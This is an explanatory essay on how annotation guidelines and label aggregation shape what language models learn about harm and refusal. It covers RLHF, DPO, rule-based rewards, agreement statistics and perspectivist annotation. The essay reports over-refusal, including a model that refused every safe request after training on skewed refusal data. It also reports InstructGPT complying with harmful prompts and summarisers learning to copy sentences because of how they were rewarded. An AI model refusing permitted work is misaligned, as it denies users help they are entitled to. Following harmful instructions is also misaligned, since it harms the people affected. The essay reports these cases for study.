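# How annotation guidelines shape what language models learn about harm and refusal

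## From a written instruction to a model's behaviour

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that annotators follow when they label data for a machine-learning system. An annotator may be a person or a model. For large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, annotators use the guidelines to decide which of two responses is better, what counts as harmful, and when declining a request is better than answering it. Developers train the language model on these labels, so an instruction that users never read can affect which questions a chatbot answers.

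These labels come late in training. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, so it can produce good advice, bad advice and common errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it half the time. Nobody has a formula for the responses a developer does want, so developers collect comparisons between responses. They do this because, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

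### One request under two guidelines

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day before it harms the liver. Most people who ask have a headache or a feverish relative, but a few may be thinking of hurting themselves. The developer has the model write two responses. Response A declines to discuss doses and suggests asking a pharmacist. Response B gives the daily maximum on the packet, warns that liver damage can begin before a person feels ill, and tells anyone who has gone over the limit to seek emergency care at once.

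Five annotators compare the two responses under a guideline whose key sentence is "prefer the safer response". Four choose A because a refusal cannot supply a dangerous number. The fifth chooses B because someone who has already taken too much needs the warning. The developer then combines the five votes into one label, a step known as aggregation. Here the developer uses the majority vote, so A is labelled "chosen" and B "rejected".

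If the guideline is instead "prefer the more helpful response unless the request falls in a listed category", and the list includes methods of self-harm, four annotators see an ordinary question about medicine, find no category that fits, and choose B. The fifth reads it as a question about overdose and chooses A. This reverses the majority label, even though the request, the responses and the five people are the same, and either instruction could appear in a sensible guideline.

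A list of categories narrows annotators' discretion but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide where each request belongs. The labelling method in Lyu and Rahmani's *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) makes this step visible. A language model fills in a form about each request and response (the topic, whether the request asks for a specific method, whether the response is a refusal), and eight hand-written rules turn the entries into a verdict. If the form puts the paracetamol question under a benign topic, the rules class response B as helpful compliance and A as an unjustified refusal. If the entries are "self-harm" and "specific method", A becomes a justified refusal, B becomes harmful compliance, and the label flips. Judged against the plurality vote of six human raters, the model wrongly marked 43 of 182 requests as asking for step-by-step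 instructions, and it never made the opposite mistake. On a sensitive topic, that error can lead the rules to class an unjustified refusal as justified.

### What training does with the label

The developer now has a record with three parts: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. A collection of such records is preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from these records to give any response a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores with choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

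P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

As Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73% and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice, which is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2. Under "prefer the safer response", the paracetamol pair pushes the refusal's score up relative to the answer's, and under the other guideline it pushes the refusal's score down. A single pair moves the scores very little, but a guideline governs every pair in the collection, so the small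 shifts it causes add up.

Reducing annotators' judgements to one score loses information. The lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists the assumptions behind a single scale of value and finds that almost none hold for this kind of labelling, because preferences change over time, depend on framing and have several dimensions. Lambert reports that some projects let annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, for instance on an eight-point scale, but then reduce the answer to a binary signal. A "chosen" response was preferred to the alternative but may not be good. Taking a majority vote also discards the fact that, say, one annotator in five disagreed, which affects the size of the reward gap the model learns.

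In the last stage of RLHF, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

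Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. They showed that the best solution to the RLHF problem already implies a score for each response:

score = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, so a developer can put this expression straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. With the "safer" guideline, the paracetamol pair makes the refusal likelier and the answer less likely, with nothing in between.

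Neither method takes the guideline as an input. Each comparison records that the annotator preferred A to B but not why, so a model can learn behaviour that the guideline never addressed. In an early case, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used 60,000 human comparisons to train models to summarise articles (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Their instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and that some annotators may have checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. They did not repeat the training with a different instruction, so this explanation is untested, though it fits how the method works.

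### How refusal data differs

Most preference data compares two attempts to answer. Picking the better attempt does not produce a safety label, even when the annotator is an expert. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined 5,168 comparisons of medical answers in which clinicians also scored each answer on safety. In 46% of the votes, the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one, and in 4% it scored lower. Many of the 46% may be pairs of equally harmless answers, so the figure is not an error rate. But it does mean that such votes give a model much less information about harm than the number of votes suggests.

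Refusal data therefore contains comparisons of a different sort. Some compare complying with refusing, as the paracetamol pair does, and the same refusal should win for one prompt and lose for another. Others compare the manner of two refusals. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI policy under which the target response is a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A soft refusal is more tailored, for example an empathetic reply to someone who mentions self-harm that still withholds methods. The paper's sample instruction for requests that call for a hard refusal uses a scale from 1 to 7. A short apology with a statement of inability earns 7, each fault such as judgemental language takes off a point, and disallowed content lowers the score to 1.

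A data set may give a model many examples of when to refuse and none of how to refuse well. The 465 pairs that Lyu and Rahmani used for DPO are an example. They rank their verdicts, from best to worst, as helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. Of the pairs, 373 place helpful compliance above an unjustified refusal, 90 place a justified refusal above harmful compliance, and 2 place partial compliance above an unjustified refusal. Under their rules, two refusals of the same request always have the same rank, and their procedure drops ties, so no pair compares one refusal with another.

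The form that annotators fill in can also be biased. *FalseReject* (2025), a data set for reducing needless refusals, asked annotators whether a blanket refusal could miss a chance for constructive engagement, fail to give guidance or overlook the educational value of an explanation. The question covers three ways a refusal can fail but leaves out the ways an answer can. OpenAI has since moved away from the choice between complying and refusing. The training method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), used for GPT-5, penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards help, including indirect help. Response B would probably score well under this method, though someone still has to write definitions of "unsafe" and "severe".

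### Four choices, and how to check them

Whoever collects such data makes four choices:

- who annotates;
- what the annotators are told;
- how anyone checks the labels;
- how several labels become one.

Ziegler and colleagues hired annotators through the contractor Scale AI and gave them written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. They sent 5% of the questions to five different annotators to measure agreement. When they compared finished models, they used the majority of three votes. Few developers publish this much detail. Lambert describes intricate instruction documents that buyers and vendors agree on between themselves, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data.

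The usual check is inter-annotator agreement. Its simplest form, raw agreement, is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1. If 1 means "harmful", Meg marks two items as harmful and Owen marks four, with only one item in common. They agree on that item and on the five that neither marks as harmful, so raw agreement is 60%.

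Much of this could be luck. Cohen's kappa asks how often two people with these habits would agree if each labelled at random. Both would say "harmful" with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and both "harmless" with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which makes 0.56 in total. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was possible:

κ = (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.09

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It pools all twenty labels, six "harmful" and fourteen "harmless", and computes how often two labels drawn from the pool would differ, which is about 0.442. The observed disagreement is 0.40, so

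α = 1 − 0.40 / 0.442 ≈ 0.095

On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Meg and Owen are close to 0. For preference data, alpha has the advantage of handling any number of annotators, missing labels and graded scales.

The correction matters most when one label is rare, as "harmful" often is. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give an example in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Agreement by chance would be 90.5%, so observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. They also warn that high agreement does not prove the labels are right, since two annotators may share a prejudice. Low agreement can also have more than one cause. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when choosing among four texts, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had designed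 the task themselves.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Whether low agreement is a fault depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the single belief set out in the guideline, so disagreement means that an annotator made a mistake or that the guideline has a gap. This suits a company that needs a model to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, each person gives their own judgement, and the spread of labels is the finding, as in a survey. This suits a researcher studying how views of harm differ, but representing those views accurately may take dozens or hundreds of annotators for each item.

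To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and works with more than two annotators.

| What the group received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
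| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same "criteria" question with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The last row is the most useful for anyone writing a guideline, because it shows that asking about criteria with only a brief definition produced no more agreement than openly asking for an opinion. The annotators also disagreed about much the same posts. "Prefer the safer response" is this kind of instruction, since it leaves each annotator to decide what "safer" means. The experiment used yes-or-no labels on social media posts, so the exact figures may not carry over to comparisons of chatbot responses.

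Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general. They advise choosing one deliberately, according to the intended use, and documenting the choice. They argue that data sets whose makers never chose neither capture an interpretable range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently.

That advice leaves open which approach a developer should choose when the data will teach a model about harm. People who work on the problem hold three views. The first is that developers should define harm in the guideline and annotators should apply the definition. The second, perspectivism, is that differing labels carry information and developers should keep them through training and evaluation. The third, more cautious view is that nobody should aggregate labels before checking that they measure something stable.

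The views differ on what a disagreement is, who has the authority to settle it, and what has to happen before five votes are combined into one label. On the paracetamol question, one annotator disagreed with the other four. Someone who wants the guideline to define harm would correct that annotator or add a line about overdose to the guideline. A perspectivist would keep the dissenting vote. Someone who doubts that the labels are stable would first ask all five the same question again to see whether their answers change.

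## The case for defining harm in the guideline and having annotators apply it

People who want the developer to define harm argue that a deployed product needs one policy, which the company must be able to state when a user, a journalist or a court asks about it. If a chatbot instead mirrored the annotators' split on the paracetamol question, it would refuse four times in five. Two people with the same headache could then get different answers, and nobody at the company could tell them why.

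Their second argument is that people can inspect and correct a written rule more easily than the unwritten habits of individual annotators. If a model refuses too many medical questions because of the sentence "prefer the safer response", someone can find the sentence, argue about it and replace it.

The third argument is that vague instructions don't produce neutral judgements, because annotators fill the gaps with what they know. Mu and colleagues describe an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked responses to users who mentioned self-harm. Some annotators favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone outside the US. They weren't careless, since the number may be the most useful line in the reply for an American user. But it is hard to see their preference as a difference in values that a developer ought to preserve. A line in the instructions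 about users in other countries would probably have prevented it.

These arguments require somebody to write down a definition of harm, take responsibility for it and change it when it fails, but they don't require harm to have one true definition. Who should help write the definition, and whether the public should, is a separate question.

### Screening the annotators and ranking the criteria

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is an early and well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the researchers chose about 40 contractors from a larger pool. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. The researchers also rated candidates' written replies to delicate prompts out of 7, and asked them for which topics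 and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. They aimed for at least 75% agreement with their own labels and an average score of 6 for the written replies, but treated these as soft cutoffs. The researchers' judgement therefore shaped the group before anyone produced a training label.

In the final evaluation, annotators were asked to check that each response was helpful, truthful and harmless, and their instructions gave examples of each. When these criteria conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness came before helpfulness for most tasks. Annotators could put helpfulness first only if one response was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task did not involve a high-stakes matter such as medical advice, legal advice, therapy or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive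 from a customer assistant who was trying to help. The instructions ended with a request that annotators use their best judgement.

The paracetamol question is a medical one, so the exception does not apply, and annotators cannot choose response B merely because it is more helpful. But B may also count as harmless, since the instructions list "not giving bad real-world advice" as an example of harmless behaviour, and B gives good advice. An annotator who reads the instructions that way sees no conflict between the criteria and chooses B, while one who thinks any dose is dangerous sees a conflict and chooses A. Annotators therefore still have to decide whether the criteria conflict before they can use the ranking.

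During training, Ouyang and colleagues gave annotators the opposite order, with helpfulness to the user first, because the alternative meant deciding when a model should refuse, which they left to later work. They write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that the models usually follow an instruction even when doing so could cause harm. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The models behaved as annotators had been asked to prefer, but Ouyang and colleagues did not train a second model with the criteria reversed, so it is unknown how much of this behavior the instruction caused. They also suspect that the models hedge on simple questions because annotators were told to reward epistemic humility.

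"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the 2022 InstructGPT paper, describes a change that supports the case for specific definitions. OpenAI's researchers first asked annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the response contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

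After this preparation, the training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high for such a complex task, and it is close to the 73% agreement among researchers in earlier work on summaries. For most comparisons, though, they paid only one annotator to give a label, so the training data usually doesn't show where annotators would have disagreed.

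### Breaking one hard question into easier ones

OpenAI's narrower questions were a partial step, and in the same year DeepMind went further with a chatbot called Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how the researchers divided the requirements for good dialogue into rules in ordinary language and asked annotators about each rule separately. One rule was "Do not pretend to have a human identity". Judging whether a reply broke that rule is a much smaller task than judging whether the reply was harmful. The researchers then trained a second reward model to detect when a response broke a given rule. DeepMind (2022) called the rules preliminary and said that a better set would need input on many topics from experts, including policy makers and social scientists.

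*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a data set from Peking University, switched to asking annotators smaller questions partway through the project. Its 70 annotators, hired through a data-labelling company, were selected from a pool of roughly 200, and each had matched at least 90% of the research team's answers on a test. For the first two weeks, they judged in a single pass whether a question and its answer were safe together, then ranked the alternative answers. The researchers rejected every batch the company submitted. They and the annotators disagreed about whether an incorrect answer was also harmful, and about how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control or marijuana legalisation. Much of the ranking data was unusable, because a ranking by harmlessness means little if the safety label it depends on is wrong.

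Ji and colleagues blamed their own criteria, which had been too simple. They split the work into two stages. In the first, annotators checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, including self-harm, privacy violation and financial crime, and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. In the second, they could see the safety labels and ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. In quality-control checks, agreement rose by about 15% after the change. Over two months it rose from between 60% and 70% to between 88% and 92%. The researchers attribute much of the rise to the two stages, but the annotators also had two months of practice and discussed their questions almost daily, so the new format cannot account for all of it.

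The BeaverTails guideline also shows what readers can learn from a published definition. Its entry for medical misinformation classes "yes, as long as you can control other intake sources" as an unsafe answer to someone who asks whether 4,000 mg of salt is safe to eat. A false account of an election in Ukraine counts as safe because the error does not involve personal safety, law or morality. Strong opinions on politics count as unsafe. For the harmlessness ranking, annotators learn that a flat refusal is safe but that an answer with more guidance and objective facts is safer. By that wording, response B to the paracetamol question should rank above the refusal on harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Readers may well object to some of these choices, particularly the ones about politics and false news, which illustrates the second argument, that people can only object to definitions that are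 written down.

Meta took a similar approach on a larger scale with its Llama 2 family of models. *Llama 2* (2023) lists three broad kinds of risk: illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice, which includes medical advice. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out a bad response, then used the guideline to choose the safest of several responses. Under the guideline, a good response first deals with any immediate danger, then explains the risks, then gives further information if possible. Meta revised the guideline as it found new risks.

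Meta also recorded whether each response in a safety comparison was safe. In 18% of the pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer response. This is a clear example of the prescriptive approach. Where an annotator's preference contradicted the definition, Meta followed the definition and did not train the reward model on the disagreement.

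In more than four-fifths of the remaining pairs, the two responses had the same safety label, so the annotator had to choose based on finer differences. On Meta's safety test set, the resulting reward model picked the annotator's choice 94% of the time when the annotator had called it "significantly better", but only 55% when the annotator had called it "negligibly better" or was unsure. Meta's annotators also agreed with each other less when the responses were similar. A written definition seems to help mainly with cases that are already fairly clear.

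### From a rule to a reward

In all of these projects, annotators turned the definition into labels, and a reward model had to infer the definition from them. If the developer changed the definition, the existing labels still followed the old version. Mu and colleagues set out to remove this labelling step with rule-based rewards. They noticed that careful labelling instructions are already a list of specific rules with examples, which a language model can apply.

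The method begins with a content policy that sorts requests. The policy used in the experiments covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and divides each area into categories. Self-harm has one category for neutral, educational, recovery-related and fictional material, another for statements of intent, and a third for requests for instructions or encouragement.

A behaviour policy then assigns each category a type of response. The model should comply with requests in the first self-harm category and give a soft refusal in the other two. It should give a hard refusal to requests for help with a crime, but answer requests to summarise the history of a crime.

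Mu and colleagues then use 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgemental language" and "provides resources". A grader language model reads the prompt and the response and answers yes or no to each proposition. The method uses the probability the grader gives to "yes", so a doubtful case can score 0.6.

Ranking rules combine the propositions into five classes, from an ideal response down to one with disallowed content. The rules differ by type of response. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but counts as a fault in a hard one. Specific resources, such as web links, count against a soft refusal, so the US hotline number that some annotators had favoured would count against it too.

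The last step turns the grader's answers into a number and adds it to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is the probability the grader gives to one proposition or to one of the five classes, and each w is a weight. A hard refusal uses 20 of these features, a soft refusal 23 and compliance 18.

Suppose a user asks for a program that steals passwords. The content policy classes this as criminal advice, and the behaviour policy calls for a hard refusal. The example below simplifies the arithmetic by using four propositions, invented weights and a grader that is certain of every answer. The weights are +1 for an apology, +1 for a statement that the model cannot help, −1.5 for judgemental language and −3 for disallowed content.

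| Response | Helpfulness score | Rule-based part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 1.0 | 1 + 1 = 2.0 | 3.0 |
| The same, plus "You should be ashamed of asking." | 1.2 | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1.7 |
| A working program | 2.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 |

On helpfulness alone the program wins and the plain refusal comes last. The rule-based part reverses the order.

Mu and colleagues do not choose the weights by hand. They have a model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, for example one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one with disallowed content. For every pair in which the policy ranks response a above response b, the weights incur a penalty:

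penalty = max(0, 1 + total(b) − total(a))

The penalty is zero once a leads by at least 1. In the table, the plain refusal leads the judgemental one by 1.3, so that pair has no penalty. If the weight for judgemental language were −1, the lead would shrink to 0.8, the penalty would be 0.2, and fitting would lower the weight further. Because there are few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's prompts.

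The first step, assigning a category, still requires judgement. As in Lyu and Rahmani's method, the category assigned to the paracetamol question decides whether A or B wins. Mu and colleagues had both annotators and an automatic system assign a response type to their training prompts. The annotators agreed with 96% of the system's soft-refusal labels, 90% of its hard-refusal labels and 85% of its comply labels. Disagreement was most common on requests the system labelled comply, where a mistake leads to over-refusal, that is, declining a request that the policy says to answer.

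### What the comparison with human feedback shows

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. One learned only from helpfulness data, one also learned from human feedback on safety, and one learned from rule-based rewards. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. The prompts included 283 that a model should answer and 70 that called for a hard refusal.

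| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback on safety | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it falls quickly if either is low. It counts a disallowed answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. A company that is much more concerned about disallowed answers could reasonably prefer the human-feedback model, which produced no disallowed content in this test. The helpfulness-only model also looks better here than it should. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it avoided unsafe content only 69% of the time by the team's automatic measure, compared with 96% for rule-based rewards and nearly 100% for human feedback.

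The human annotators also had rules, so the table does not show that written rules beat human opinion. They knew the content and behaviour policies and had been labelling similar prompts for several months. For each prompt they collected four responses, rated them from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, and supplied an ideal response.

The instructions called for varied responses to each prompt but did not specify how often a safe prompt should come with an example of a needless refusal. Only about a third of the safe prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many refusals marked as good as refusals marked as bad. These safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, yet the first model trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation set, while getting a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues repaired the data by inserting refusals from a list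 of about 50 as bad responses to safe prompts, and then trained again. The 91.7 in the table is for the model trained on the repaired data.

The experiment compares two ways of teaching a model similar rules. When the model learns the rules from annotators' comparisons, the mix of examples matters as well as the accuracy of each label. Every annotator can follow the guideline correctly while the data as a whole teaches something the guideline forbids. Rule-based rewards penalize each needless refusal the model produces in training. That makes it more realistic to promise that developers can correct a written rule. When the team added rule-based rewards to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, over-refusals fell by 10% without relabelling.

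The method depends on a capable grader. The largest model averaged 94% accuracy in judging the propositions, the next size down 75%, and the smallest 44%. The method suits behaviour that someone can break into checkable statements, and Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to something like the quality of an essay. They also warn that handing the judging to a model reduces human supervision and may magnify the model's biases. And they assume that the relevant people have already deliberated and agreed on the policy.

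### Guidelines with models as their readers

Rule-based rewards are part of a wider shift from human annotators to models in applying the guideline. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares responses using a list of written principles. Mu and colleagues object that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the model to decide what is harmful. The instruction "prefer the safer response" creates the same problem for human annotators.

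Meta's Llama Guard, a model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, works from more detailed instructions. *Llama Guard* (2023) says such a classifier needs a taxonomy of risks and, for each risk, a guideline that separates encouraged from discouraged outputs. The paper notes that companies have no common standard for either. The researchers designed the classifier to adapt to different guidelines, whereas annotators would need retraining after each policy change.

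In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It planned to use the document as a guideline for researchers and annotators who create RLHF data, and it was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. Later that year it described deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the relevant safety policy and reason about it before answering. Anthropic has moved further from a rulebook. Its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains the company's reasons and keeps absolute prohibitions to a short list. Claude uses the text to write training examples and rank responses.

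Anyone can read these documents and complain about them, which is the main advantage of a written definition. But they differ in how much discretion they allow. A list of 21 propositions leaves a grader little room for judgement and fails on cases that nobody foresaw. An explanation of reasons may cover such cases, but the model then has to weigh the reasons, much as InstructGPT's annotators had to use their best judgement. Publishing a document does not guarantee that the model follows it, so developers still need to test the model's behaviour against it.

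### Whether agreement shows that a definition works

Annotator agreement is the usual evidence that a guideline is good, but a developer can produce agreement without having a good definition of harm. It can hire people who already share its judgement, coach the others, and reject work that departs from its own answers. OpenAI used a screening test to select people who shared its judgement, and the BeaverTails team used all three methods.

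The BeaverTails figures partly support the objection. The rise to between 88% and 92% was measured in quality-control checks against the research team's standards. The contract required at least 90% agreement on a sample of each batch, and the labelling company's reviewers had inspected the work beforehand. When Ji and colleagues compared annotators with one another on the larger version of the data set, agreement was 81.7% on whether a question and answer were safe, 62.4% on which answer was more helpful and 60.9% on which was more harmless.

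These agreement rates also need correcting for chance. About 45% of the items were labelled "safe" and 55% "unsafe", so two people labelling at random at those rates would agree about 51% of the time. After correcting for this, agreement on safety labels is roughly 0.63, which is respectable. For the rankings, two people guessing between two answers would agree 50% of the time, so the 60.9% agreement corresponds to only about 0.22. The two-stage guideline got annotators to agree fairly reliably on whether an answer was safe, but only weakly on which answer was safer, which is the judgement preference training uses.

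In the InstructGPT project, at least, selecting annotators who matched the researchers does not explain why the annotators agreed with each other. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors, gave them no screening test and used none of their labels for training. Members of this group agreed with each other more often than the training annotators did (77.3% compared with 72.6%) and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The two groups may still have shared assumptions that neither the test nor the vendors could reveal.

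A subtler version of the objection is that annotators can give the same label for different reasons. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino et al., 2024) tested this with four annotators, 200 sentences from news articles and 12 guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. One pair assigned labels. The other pair recorded only which guidelines applied to each sentence, without seeing the labels researchers would later derive from them. This pair disagreed about the guidelines in 115 cases, but in 66 of these their choices still led to the same label. An ordinary agreement score would have counted all 66 as matches. The pair who assigned labels reported relying more on their own criteria as the work went on and consulting the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. Matching labels probably hide different reasons in refusal data too, though the proportions may differ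 because the study had only four annotators and a task unrelated to harm. Two annotators could both reject the same response, one because it mentions a dose and the other because it lacks a hotline number, and the developer would need a different correction for each.

Someone who wants the developer to define harm can accept that annotators in a prescriptive project agree because they were trained to. Driving examiners are also trained to apply a shared standard, and that doesn't discredit the driving test. But high agreement then shows only that the developer has taught annotators its definition, not that the definition is good. If the guideline counted every medical question as harmful, annotators would agree almost perfectly, and the model would refuse to answer questions about paracetamol.

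Evidence that the definition is good has to come from somewhere else, such as requests whose proper treatment is not in dispute. Mu and colleagues found the fault in their human-feedback data when they gave the trained model safe requests and it refused them all. Recording which guideline an annotator applied would help to locate such faults earlier, but it takes longer. In the study by Ruggeri and colleagues, it took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labelling. Few developers would spend that much extra time on a million comparisons, but they could do it for a sample.

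## The case for keeping annotators' disagreement

Anthropic collected a large set of preference data while mostly leaving the meanings of "helpful" and "harmless" to its crowdworkers' intuitions. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they wanted to test training methods, not to prescribe definitions. The crowdworkers held text conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In conversations about helpfulness, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In conversations about harm, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response.

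Anthropic chose its regular workers by spot-checking how well they wrote, and did not filter anyone by agreement. The researchers hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as valuable as a smaller set with closer checks. They later compared about 320 of the crowdworkers' choices with their own and found that about 63% matched, which they call poor. Guessing would produce 50%, so agreement corrected for chance is about 0.26. The BeaverTails annotators, who had a detailed guideline, reached about 0.22 with one another when ranking answers for harmlessness. The two figures come from different people judging different texts, but they suggest that choosing the less harmful of two responses is hard with or without a definition.

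In Röttger and colleagues' terms, Anthropic's instructions were mostly descriptive, because they asked people for their own judgement. Anthropic did tell workers that lying isn't helpful, and suggested that its regular workers treat factual errors as harmful. But the project was not perspectivist, because it had no means of keeping the differences between people. Each choice came from the one person holding the conversation, so nobody else's judgement of the same pair was recorded. Only about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic then trained a single reward model on all the choices with equal weight, although the interface had recorded how strongly people preferred their choice.

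Suppose one annotator thinks any talk of drug doses is harmful and another thinks it is harmful to turn away someone in pain. The reward model would receive both sets of choices with no sign that they came from people with different views, so it would learn something in between, weighted by how many choices each person made. Perspectivists want developers to keep each label attached to the person who gave it, and to decide openly what to do when labels differ.

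### What a majority vote leaves out

Perspectivists think that questions about harm often have no single correct answer. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that the same text may be offensive to some people and not to others, in which case the majority's label isn't the only correct one. By contrast, if four people say that a photograph shows a cat and a fifth says it shows a dog, the fifth probably wasn't paying attention.

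Disagreement of this sort is common. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used a data set of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people, and found that annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic. A majority vote can hide this disagreement. In earlier work they cite, a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.73 when the outvoted annotators' labels were also counted.

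The people a comment targets are especially likely to be outvoted. Suppose that one annotator in ten belongs to the targeted group and that five annotators, drawn at random, label the comment. The five will include nobody from the group 59% of the time, and the group will have a majority less than 1% of the time. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of the targeted group are usually well placed to judge, since they would suffer the harm and probably know most about it.

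One model predicts which group a text targets and how annotators from that group would rate it. Its average error in predicting one person's rating, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.69, compared with 0.88 for a model given no information about the annotators. Demographic details alone lowered the error to 0.79, and so did a short survey about people's experiences online. A developer could therefore get part of the benefit without asking annotators about their religion or sexuality.

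The affected group is harder to identify for refusals. Answering the paracetamol question might harm someone considering an overdose, while refusing might harm someone who has already taken one. Asking only the people affected could therefore produce another split vote.

The argument that I find hardest to dismiss would be about responsibility.

If most of a company's annotators are men, a majority vote can give men's opinions extra weight in judging comments about women, without anyone having chosen to do so. A company that did this openly would have to defend the decision. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on annotation and conclude that treating disagreement as noise is a choice about governance, though developers usually present it as a technical step.

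Munir and colleagues also describe annotators who give the answer they think the client wants because they fear losing pay. This is one more reason not to take high agreement in projects like BeaverTails as a sign that people share the client's view of harm.

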